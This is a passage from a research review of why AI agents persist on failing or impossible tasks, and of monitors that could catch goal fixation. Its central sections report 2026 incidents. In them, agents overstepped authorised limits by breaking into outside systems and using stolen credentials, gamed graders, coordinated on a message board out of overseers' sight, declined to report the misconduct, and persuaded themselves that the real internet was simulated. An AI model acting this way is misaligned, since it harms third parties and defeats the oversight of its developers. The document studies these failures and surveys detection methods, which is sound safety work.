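Okcu and colleagues found a stronger effect within single decisions. They took part of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning about one position in a grid and inserted it into the prompt for another position where the model had chosen a different move. The model then gave the move from the first position a probability of 60–67%, and its original move only 13–17%. A single sentence endorsing the model's second-choice move often changed its preference. This worked every time when the model gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. The kind of text that keeps an agent on a failing line could therefore also help to redirect it, though less reliably once the agent is nearly certain.

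A failed tool call in the transcript can make a model more likely to repeat that call, even when an error message follows it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) compares how likely small models are to write a particular call before they try it and after the prompt records its failure. The call's presence in the transcript made a repeat more likely and the error message made it less likely, but the first effect was larger by a median of 7 to 1. Since the models were already responding to the error messages, clearer messages might not be enough to stop the repetition.

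If the context causes agents to persist, removing it should help. The restarts of failed bug repairs described earlier fit this prediction. Luo and colleagues tried a milder form of removal with GLM-4.5. When the record of a run neared the model's context limit, the harness deleted everything except the system prompt and had the agent reread its notes. They report that this made extra steps more useful than letting the run continue. But the deletion also freed up space in the context, which could also explain the gain, and an agent's notes can preserve a wrong hypothesis.

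Early assumptions may also make agents stop too soon, since an agent that is sure of a wrong rule has little reason to keep testing it. On a puzzle about letter sequences, the five models averaged between 54 and 99 tool calls when they had to take 50 steps, but between 18 and 25 when they could submit whenever they liked. Qwen3-235B scored 6.44 points lower with that freedom, which Luo and colleagues suggest may be due to overconfidence.

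### Choosing one step at a time

An agent could also get stuck because it judges each step only by that step's own chance of success. Suppose moving from module A to module B in the earlier debugging example takes as much effort as one probe. The first step towards B is reading unfamiliar code, which has no chance of finding the bug by itself, while another probe of A always has some chance. An agent that compares only the next step will therefore never leave A. An agent that looks two steps ahead will leave after three failures at the latest, because by then two more probes of A have a 17% chance of finding the bug, while reading B's code and probing it once has a 48% chance.

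*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary step-by-step reasoning picks whichever step has the best immediate score. It proves that an agent that always does this can do arbitrarily badly, because that step may lead nowhere while a lower-scoring one leads to a large reward. Keeping several candidate paths open, a method called beam search, doesn't remove the problem if the agent still ranks them by immediate scores.

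They tested this with questions that require following links through a network of facts, such as from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Every network contained a route to the answer. They also added traps, first steps that looked best immediately but led away from the answer. Their method, FLARE, simulates paths three steps ahead, has a language model score the results, takes one step and plans again.

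| Method | Took a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovered after first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Short lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

Looking ahead made recovery four to five times as likely, but even FLARE failed to recover about 70% of the time. Its advantage came largely from avoiding early errors. Every method failed when forced to start with a trap, and all did about equally well when forced to start with a correct step. These results support the view that the first choice matters most. They also suggest that some of the failures to recover happened because traps are hard to escape, rather than because agents were reluctant to change course.

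The results may not carry over to newer agents, because the models tested were versions of Llama and GPT-4o. Simulating the future is also much easier in a network of known facts than in a debugging session, where the agent can't know a test's result in advance. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, FLARE raised a simple agent's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. But another agent reached 77.4% without FLARE. It reasoned before acting and had been trained with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely, so training may provide much of the same benefit.

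### Beliefs that do not determine the action

None of this fully explains the agents that kept using a broken search tool after correctly judging its results useless. Okcu and colleagues looked for a similar gap between judgment and action in their grid experiment.

In one study, researchers estimated gpt-oss-20b's beliefs about its situation from its internal activations, and its preferences from the moves it made. The belief-action gap is the value the model loses, according to those preferences, by making its chosen move instead of the best move given its beliefs. The gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. Reasoning seems to have brought the model's actions closer to its beliefs, even though the estimated beliefs became less precise. These estimates are rough, because even after the model had reasoned, its estimated preferences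 could be used to predict only 45% of moves correctly in unfamiliar situations, where guessing among the four moves would get 25%.

The model gradually narrowed its choice of move until it reached the commitment point, typically about halfway through its reasoning. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. The chance that its preferred move would change by the next checkpoint fell from 13.3% to 1.9%.

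Few of the model's changes in preferred move followed a corrected belief. Okcu and colleagues asked the model six factual questions about its current situation at many points in its reasoning. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 switches from a good move to a bad one, all six answers stayed correct. In three other examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then tried to walk into it.

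This experiment shows that a model may not act on a correct belief even in its next action. It can't show why an agent stays with a line over many steps, because the model saw only the current grid and had no record of its earlier moves.

Agents may also hold on to a wrong belief because they never encounter the evidence against it. In another experiment, Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer and ask the agent to check it. This lowered accuracy by 15 to 44 percentage points in six models, for different reasons:

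- GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol searched in ways that turned up much less opposing evidence.
- Qwen3-Next usually found the evidence but often didn't open it.
- Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 usually opened it but still gave more wrong answers.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. In the other models, some of the effect may come from deference to the user rather than attachment to a hypothesis.

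The models also responded differently to an instruction to look for evidence against the leading hypothesis. It raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points, although GLM-5 opened opposing documents about as often as before. MiniMax M2.5 opened them more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. Getting an agent to read contrary evidence is therefore not always enough to improve its accuracy, and when the instruction does help, the reason may be something else.

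### Rewards for finishing

Agents might keep trying because training rewards them for completed tasks. Suppose an agent thinks that a task is impossible with probability $q$, and that it would otherwise succeed with probability $p$ if it continued. Completing the task earns a reward of 1, and correctly stopping on an impossible task earns $s$. If further steps are free, the agent should stop when

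$$q\,s > (1-q)\,p$$

If training gives no reward for stopping, $s = 0$ and the agent should continue as long as it has any chance of success. If the reward for a correct stop equals the reward for a completed task and $p$ is 0.5, the agent should stop once $q$ exceeds one third. An agent that trains only on solvable tasks never learns when stopping is right, because stopping always forfeits a possible reward.

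*Bench2Robust* (2026) describes a training reward that gives agents nothing for correctly stopping on an impossible task. Agents receive up to 1 for completing a task and up to 0.3 for partial progress. The reward for completion declines after 12 steps but never falls below 0.3 unless the agent repeats itself too much, so a very late success still scores at least as high as the best failure. The paper therefore doesn't treat its training on impossible tasks as evidence that agents learn to stop from reward, since its rules tell them when to stop.

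The argument could also explain why agents often quit long engineering tasks shortly after they submit something. If training mostly uses tasks that either pass or fail, an agent gets no extra reward for improving a solution that already passes. But the argument doesn't easily explain why models differ so much. On the blocked repair tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually used its whole budget and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, though both developers presumably reward their models for finishing work.

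A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, reward only one for stopping correctly, and compare how long each persists on new, impossible tasks. No such experiment seems to have been published.

In the closest available study, *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's successful runs on command-line tasks, cutting each run off after roughly 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens. They report that the shortest examples taught the model to stop too early and the longest taught it to persist too long. The trained model succeeded in 78 attempts with the 4,000-token cutoff, 111 with the 12,000-token cutoff and 110 with the 16,000-token cutoff. Its successful runs averaged 10.8 rounds of interaction with the 12,000-token cutoff and 12.7 with the 16,000-token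 cutoff.

Longer examples clearly helped on some tasks that required recovery from errors. On a task to repair a broken Fortran build, the model succeeded in 2 of 8 attempts when trained on the shortest examples and 7 of 8 when trained on the longest. The evidence for over-persistence is weaker. Successful runs may be longer because the model solved problems that take longer, and one of the two main cases, a task in the text editor Vim, doesn't fit the pattern well. The model trained on the longest examples averaged 23 rounds per run on that task, compared with 13 for the 8,000-token version, but the model trained on the shortest examples averaged 28. All four versions learned only from completed tasks, so the study can't show what happens when training includes correct decisions to stop.

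Rewarding success doesn't always produce persistence. In *Learning to Persist in Visual Search* (2026), models trained with standard reinforcement learning to find things in images did not reliably learn to notice and correct failed attempts. The researchers had to change the training so that a failed attempt no longer ended the search. Rewarding success may teach agents to keep trying only if they already retry often enough during training to be rewarded for it.

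### What the prompt asks for

Of the possible causes of persistence, instructions have the clearest experimental support, at least for some models. As described earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 kept searching with a broken tool until its budget ran out, but answered when given a clearer prompt. Coding agents on blocked tasks stopped much sooner when they had a tool for requesting help and instructions to use it.

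Some harnesses include instructions to persist. Hermes Agent's default system prompt, for example, tells the agent to complete the task. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of rule violations, removes those instructions in one condition. In the other, it keeps them, adds "don't stop until it's fully done", and sends the agent back to work up to six times if it stops early. Without such a comparison, an observer could easily mistake a prompt's effect for a trait of the model.

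The tone of a prompt might also matter. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) compared three prompts for Claude Sonnet 4 on nine debugging and code-review tasks. One had no motivational language, one threatened the agent with replacement, and one expressed trust in its abilities. Over five runs of the nine tasks, the agent with the plain prompt took an average of 27.6 investigative steps per run and found 38.6 problems that the task descriptions had not mentioned. The averages were 30.8 steps and 42.4 problems with the threatening prompt, and 48.0 steps and 48.2 problems with the trusting one. In an earlier comparison, the agent revised its own hypothesis six times with the trusting prompt and never with the plain one.

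The study can't show that trust made the difference, because the trusting prompt also contained a five-step debugging method, which alone could explain the extra steps and revisions. One person designed that prompt, chose the tasks from a single codebase and decided which problems counted as unmentioned. The earlier comparison also reports 51 unmentioned problems with the trusting prompt but only 33 problems in total. In the larger experiment, the difference in unmentioned problems between the trusting and threatening prompts could be due to chance. The study also didn't measure whether the agent dropped wrong hypotheses sooner or repaired more bugs, so the longer investigations don't show that it became better at judging when to stop.

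## What happened in 2026 when agents would not give up blocked tasks?

In the experiments described so far, an agent that refused to drop a blocked task mostly wasted its own budget. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that could not finish their tasks broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. Their behaviour is an example of goal fixation, the continued pursuit of a task goal despite evidence, limits or other instructions. Goal fixation is called runaway persistence when it leads an agent to use resources or take actions that nobody authorised.

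### Tasks that nobody meant to be impossible

OpenAI's technical report on its incident starts with a training run on May 8, two months before the attack. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it could not open them because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. After reasoning for a long time, the agent tried to reach the internet by breaking into the server that supplied it with software packages, but the attempt failed.

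Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It guessed that another agent might have the file and left a note on the package server asking for it. On May 13, an agent looking for the same file searched public sources without success. It then used someone's exposed access token to search Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Other agents found the notes and added their own, until the server held an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet.

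People at OpenAI also decided to continue the tests. On June 27, a security alert led OpenAI's responders to a test called ExploitGym, whose agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. After the agents' activity crashed the server on July 4, OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its security tests on July 7.

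### From an impossible task to an attack

In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a program through one specified security flaw and retrieve a flag. Some of the flaws cannot be exploited to do this. According to OpenAI, there are 198 tasks out of 898 (22%) for which no model has produced a correct answer. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites a higher estimate by the benchmark's creators, that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. The estimate is perhaps higher because agents can sometimes get a flag by a route that the task forbids.

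Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They focused on July 7 to 13, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Most or all of the others were GPT-5.6 Sol.

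On July 8, one agent concluded that the flaw in its task could never reveal the flag. Although it now had good reason to stop, it left a message on the package server asking other agents for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted there.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the grader would check how each agent obtained its flag. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent could have received full marks by submitting the calculated flag. Since a run normally ends when the agent submits its answer, agents had little chance to discover their mistake. They spent much of the next two days looking for ways to make a forbidden solution look legitimate.

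This search led them to Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions. Both motives were common. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an automated classifier found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or records of earlier runs.

Early on July 11, an agent got a Hugging Face server to release private data, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's machines. In total, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack.

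The agents did not choose to end the attack. Many of them, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. OpenAI did not find evidence linking its own agents to the attack until July 20.

Yet these agents could give up hypotheses and approaches while still pursuing the task. When their machines kept restarting, they first blamed memory errors, then dropped that theory as other agents reported counterexamples. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face hosted the programs used in ExploitGym, and seemed to lose interest when agents found no sign of this, though its run ended soon afterwards.

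### How often agents considered stopping

OpenAI reports that its models "rarely" gave up on an ExploitGym task but gives no count. Wijk and colleagues could not count these cases either, because they received about 1,300 transcripts selected for signs of the message board or the intrusion. These transcripts probably exclude agents that recognised an impossible task and quit. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those running, and nobody has published what the others did when their tasks were impossible.

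The investigators searched the transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the misconduct. They found between three and six, but none did. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it. "We can notify? No user," one wrote. The investigators did not measure how often agents thought of asking a person for help with the task itself, though agents often asked one another for help.

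Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. When an agent asked the board whether it could email a dataset's owner, another objected that this would be social engineering. The first agent obeyed. Agents could evidently restrain one another, but they treated the board as the authority.

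All these counts are uncertain. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the period they could study and could redact confidential information. They could not question the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down. The transcripts were so long that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, even though other copies of it had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

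### How the group kept agents working

A budget normally limits how long an agent can persist, but the message board let work continue after the agent that started it had stopped. About ten hours after the board's founder first posted, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes and unfinished projects. The new agent later organised hundreds of others, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to it.

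Some agents also used the board to recruit others that thought their own tasks were lost, asking them to run experiments that could wreck their own runs but might help the rest. Many agents believed that the grader would disqualify them because they had already seen a calculated flag. One agent agreed to run an experiment, then tried to delay for two hours. Another told it that it had nothing left to lose, that the result could save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its commitment. The reluctant agent concluded that the sacrifice was rational and seems to have gone ahead. The agents treated a low chance of success as a reason to take risks for the group, when it should have been a reason to stop.

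Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Many could have made that decision separately, because the agents were nearly all copies of one model, had similar tasks and shared a false belief about the grader. Peer pressure therefore may not be the main reason so many joined.

### Claude and the simulated internet

Anthropic's incidents also happened during security tests, but each run involved only one agent. Anthropic disclosed three of them on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). An outside partner had built the exercises. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but it did because of a configuration error.

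| Model | Obstacle | What the agent took the outside systems to be | How the attack ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Its plan required an account on a public website | Part of a simulated internet | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down after 24 hours | Other competitors' targets in a replica of the internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
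| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag on its target | A real company included in the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally made its target unreachable | Machines belonging to the exercise | The token budget ran out |

Only Mythos 5 and the internal research model held on to the idea that the internet was simulated. Anthropic at first largely accepted their statements, but later concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue.

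Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the agent used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Earlier, while trying to register an account, the agent had noticed bot protection that "smells like the REAL internet", but by its next action it had decided that the internet was probably simulated.

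Anthropic showed each tool result from this run, without its context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. The original agent had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. This comparison exaggerates the agent's bias, because nobody asked it to judge each result, and its prompt had given it a reason to expect a simulation.

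Even so, the evidence should have weakened that expectation. If an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each clue it finds is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, seven independent clues should lower its confidence to 44%. An agent can stay confident by supposing that the simulation copies the real internet in every detail, since no clue then counts against it. The internal research model decided that it was in such a replica after running a series of tests. When Anthropic replayed that part of the run, the model concluded in 75% of the replays that it was in a simulation.

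### Did the belief keep the agents going?

A belief that the internet was simulated does not seem to explain why Mythos 5 continued. Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the agent committed to its plan, then replayed the next few turns. The share of replays in which the agent said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted against outside systems about 45% of the time, as it had without the added evidence.

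The agent always dropped its original route when a message stated outright that the machine it was contacting was live on the public internet, but in 22% of those replays it then searched for a simulated way to upload the package. When Anthropic showed the internal research model only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, the model never attacked the real targets but always began looking for simulated ones. Both models seem to have used their belief in a simulation at least partly to justify continuing.

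Opus 4.7 had already identified its target as a real company, and further proof of this did not change its behavior. But when Anthropic added a notice to the company's system forbidding access, the share of replays in which the agent engaged with the system fell from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was reading. A direct instruction from the operator stopped it completely.

An agent's own recent actions can weaken such instructions. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when its prompt ended with a reminder of which systems it was allowed to access, but in only 40% when three of its recorded turns followed the reminder. Those turns showed the agent carrying on as before, so it may have been continuing a pattern already in its prompt, as agents did after the fabricated searches described in the previous section.

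### Agents that tried to stop, or would have

The early version of Opus 4.6 did try to give up. When it realised its target was unreachable, it ran a command to abort the task, but the command failed because of an error in Anthropic's harness. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it broke into an outside organisation's machine, which it believed was part of the exercise. The agent acted recklessly, but the harness error was what kept it on an impossible task.

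Anthropic then tested whether a way out would have changed the internal research model's behaviour by telling the model, in replays, that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. The model quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. When the replay started later, while the model was already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time. Offering a way out seems to work best before the agent starts exploring alternatives.

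Without that option, the model's decision to stop in the original run was partly luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each later stretch of ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely.

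### Weighing the explanations

Faulty tasks often triggered this behavior. On OpenAI's message board, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed were among the 22% of tasks that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. In two of Anthropic's four incidents, the agent had lost its target.

But agents respond differently to the same faulty task. Anthropic built a simulated exercise in which the only solution was outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. These rates may be too high, because another model was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 took severely harmful actions only when they thought, correctly, that at least part of the situation was fake.

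OpenAI argues that persistence made the problem worse, since agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. This may be partly because a longer run gives an agent more chances to find the board, even if it is no more willing to break rules. An agent with an impossible task also tends to work longer than one that succeeds and stops. OpenAI could separate these influences by reporting how often agents broke rules per unit of work on tasks of equal difficulty. Persistence alone is not enough to cause harm, since Claude Haiku 4.5's long runs on blocked repair tasks were mostly harmless.

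The evidence for reward seeking is stronger. In one OpenAI training task, an agent had to publish a post with a specified update time, but the website didn't let it set the time. The agent gained administrator rights, changed the time and earned the reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training an Opus-class model on 80 environments in which agents could earn rewards by cheating. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face incident, a version of Opus 4.8 trained to cheat carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. However, Anthropic could not find a single cause in training for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, and milder forms of that reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

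Some of OpenAI's agents risked their own tasks for others, which an agent that cared only about its own reward would not have done. OpenAI thinks they learned to improvise channels from training in which collaboration helped. Imitation explains how large the attack grew better than it explains how the attack began. The agent that tried to break into the package server on May 8 acted alone, as did Claude in all seven of Anthropic's runs. In Anthropic's simulation, agents could find notes from others explaining how to attack Hugging Face, and the ordinary models still did not attack. But a few notes put much less pressure on an agent than hundreds of active agents do.

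Together, the explanations account for the agents' persistence better than any one of them does alone. Impossible tasks gave agents a reason to look for another route, training had sometimes rewarded forbidden routes, and the message board spread whatever the agents found. At least two of the Claude models might also have stopped if given a working way to quit.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and stopped training models derived from it. Its action plan relies mainly on external controls, including stricter isolation, monitors that read agents' reasoning, and staff who can end a run. OpenAI also plans to reward safe behaviour more consistently in training and to make models more honest about their failures. The plan has no alignment measure specifically for teaching agents to give up on impossible tasks, and OpenAI still considers persistence crucial for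 complex work.

An agent's instructions and harness may greatly affect its behavior. In preliminary tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could cut attacks on outside infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of their previous rate.

To address blocked tasks more directly, Anthropic now asks partners to confirm that an exercise is solvable before they run it, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline. It also asks them to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the agent that it has no access. If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but an agent that was told it has no access has reason to think that the real internet is simulated. In Anthropic's own evaluations, a classifier monitors for attempts to leave the test environment,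 blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic had begun to repair its training tasks before the incidents. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as broken tasks and rewards for cheating. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

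## Can a monitor tell useful persistence from fixation?

Anthropic's classifier reacts when an agent visibly tries to leave the test environment. A more useful monitor would detect fixation before the agent does any harm. Most published monitors instead predict whether a run will fail or whether the agent has settled on one line of work. Neither is the same as detecting an agent that continues against its own evidence or past its limits.

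An agent can run out of budget and fail while doing sensible work. It can also settle on a diagnosis early and be right. An agent that breaks into a server to fetch a file it needs may complete its task, in which case an accurate failure predictor would not flag the run.

*Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) reports on failure detectors for AI models that control robots. Detectors that ignored the robot's instructions seldom flagged runs in which it did something forbidden. One, which used the model's uncertainty, flagged only 21% of these runs. A detector that read the goal from the model's internal states flagged all 95 forbidden runs, but it also flagged all 25 runs in which the robot had merely stalled.

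### Confidence predicts failure only at the end

An agent's own doubts might give early warning that a run will fail. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models, from Qwen3.5-27B to Kimi K2.6, state their confidence at every step of long web searches and expert-level exam questions. They then measured how well low confidence separated failures from successes, using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score $s$ than a randomly chosen successful one:

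$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{failed}} > s_{\text{successful}})$$

Ties count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

At the final step, the average AUROC was 0.85. Halfway through the run, neither stated confidence nor any measure of token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Combining the signals didn't help. The agents were also overconfident. Halfway through, their average stated confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded.

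Li and colleagues think an agent's early confidence doesn't help predict the outcome because agents keep changing direction. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, 87% of runs included a phrase like "let me try a different approach", and the average run had 8.5 of these switches. An agent's confidence at step 10 may therefore be about an approach it drops at step 12. Before the last switch, confidence was barely correlated with the outcome (below 0.15). Five steps after it, the correlation was 0.3 to 0.5. However, steps after the last switch are closer to the end of the run, which could explain some of the increase.

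If this explanation is right, early prediction is hard because these agents will drop a line of work. An agent with low confidence halfway through may be about to leave a bad line, and a monitor that stopped it then would prevent it from recovering.

Confidence was more informative in command-line tasks, where the AUROC at the halfway point was between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. Agents switched less often in these tasks. Their actions also changed files and settings, so an early mistake was harder to recover from than an unproductive web search.

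### Small monitors that stop runs early

In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned separate language models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to monitor coding agents. They trained the models on excerpts from past runs, labelling each excerpt according to how the run ended. At step 5 and every third step after that, the monitor reads the agent's last three actions and results and estimates the probability that the run will fail. The harness ends the run if the estimate reaches a threshold. The researchers set this threshold on a separate sample of runs, so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of the successful runs in that sample.

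The results below are for their main version of the monitor. The cost per solved task includes the cost of monitoring.

| Agent and benchmark | Change in cost per solved task | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Verified | −4.5% | 3 of 306 | 6 of 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench Verified | +0.2% | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, SWE-bench Pro | −24.2% | 40 of 144 | 30 of 69 |
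| Claude Sonnet 4.6, SWE-bench Pro | −30.6% | 9 of 107 | 21 of 106 |

In the third row, the monitor lowered the cost per solved task even though 40 of the 70 runs it stopped would have succeeded. Total spending fell by about 45%, while the number of solved tasks fell by only 28%. A user who needs those 40 tasks done would see little benefit.

The same threshold stopped 1% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs on one benchmark and 28% on SWE-bench Pro, although the monitor ranked runs about equally well on both. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because successful runs on SWE-bench Pro are longer, so each run is checked more times and has more chances to cross the threshold. A monitor like this can therefore stop an agent that would have succeeded by persisting.

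The monitor has to be cheap as well as accurate. Let $g$ be the share of the agent's costs that early stopping saves, $m$ the cost of monitoring as a share of the same costs, and $r$ the share of successful runs lost. The cost per solved task falls only if

$$g > m + r$$

Claude Opus 5 was much better than the small monitor at predicting failures by Claude Sonnet 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified. It cut the agent's costs by 16%, but its own reading added 45% and it lost 4% of the successful runs, so each solved task cost 35% more.

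*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor with only 0.6 billion parameters, which reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. The agent was Qwen3.6-27B, which fails about a third of its SWE-bench Verified tasks. With a strict threshold, the monitor saved 20% of the agent's tokens, stopping 31% of failing runs and about 5% of successful ones. With a loose threshold, it saved 49%, stopping 68% of failing runs and about 24% of successful ones. A rule that considered only the number of steps saved 11% and 34% of tokens, respectively, so much of the benefit comes from the fact that failing runs tend to be long.

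### Reading the agent's internal states

In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) predicted failure from the agent's internal activations instead of its text. After each of the first six rounds, a simple classifier called a probe estimated the chance of failure, and the harness ended the run if the estimate was too high.

Repeated checks can stop many runs that would have succeeded. If two checks each pass 98% of successful runs, 98% pass both if the checks reject the same runs, but only 96% do if they reject different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore chose the six thresholds together, to keep a target share of successful runs over the whole episode. They saved 25% to 60% of the tokens when they aimed to keep 90% of successful runs, and 14% to 45% when they aimed for 95%, depending on the model and task. A developer who wants 95% confidence that a monitor keeps at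 least 99% of successful runs must test it on at least 299 successful runs, even if the monitor stops none of them.

These savings came from models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. Over a third of the runs ended within two rounds, so the results may not apply to longer work such as a day of debugging. In the crafting game, the probe for Qwen-2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.86 after a single round. The agent had no time to persist with anything by then, so the probe must have detected something else, possibly the difficulty of the task or the agent's misunderstanding of it.

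A controller that decides when to restart an agent needs the prefix value, which all three monitors only roughly approximate. StopLoss learned to treat every excerpt from a failed run as a sign of failure, even when the agent still had a good chance of succeeding then. In the SymPy run described earlier, most continuations from step 7 succeeded, but StopLoss would have used that step as an example of a run to abort. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by also training their monitor on how many of the failing tests the agent's current patch had fixed.

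### Settled runs can be right or wrong

A monitor could instead look for the point where an agent has settled. Mehta and Datta did this by comparing Llama-3.1-70B's internal activations across repeated runs of the same question. When the activations were more alike at the fourth step, the runs later varied less in length. The correlation was −0.35 for Llama and −0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B. With three partial runs per question, a monitor could distinguish Llama's most consistent questions from its least consistent ones with an AUROC of 0.81.

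This similarity was about as high on questions that Llama consistently got wrong as on those it answered well. Much of it seems to come from the documents the agent had found. Runs that retrieved similar text varied less in length (a correlation of −0.63), and once the researchers accounted for the similarity of the retrieved text, the activations had no detectable association with consistency. On hard questions, there was almost no association even before this adjustment. Because the method needs several runs of one task, it can't identify the moment when a single agent stops considering alternatives.

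Mehta and Datta also tried telling the agent to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than when they inserted neutral text of the same length, but it was no more accurate. A developer who rewarded agents for looking settled might therefore get more consistent mistakes.

Stopping an agent once its drafts settle can save work when further revision is pointless. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) had one model write answers and another criticise them, and stopped the exchange when the drafts barely changed in meaning. Stopping early used 38% fewer tokens than always running six rounds, with no detectable loss of quality. But keeping the first draft used 86% fewer and did at least as well, so the revisions probably did little to improve the answers.

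### Signs that could reveal fixation

To detect fixation, a monitor has to compare what an agent does against the agent's evidence or limits. Four signals might help, though researchers have studied them mostly for other purposes.

| Signal | What a monitor needs | Use as a trigger so far |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated actions | A log of actions and results | Passing control to another model |
| Effort after sufficient evidence | A rule for when the evidence is sufficient | Reminders about known types of obstacle |
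| Widening scope | The limits of the task | Blocking individual actions |
| Stated doubt with no change | Readable reasoning | Ending a search |

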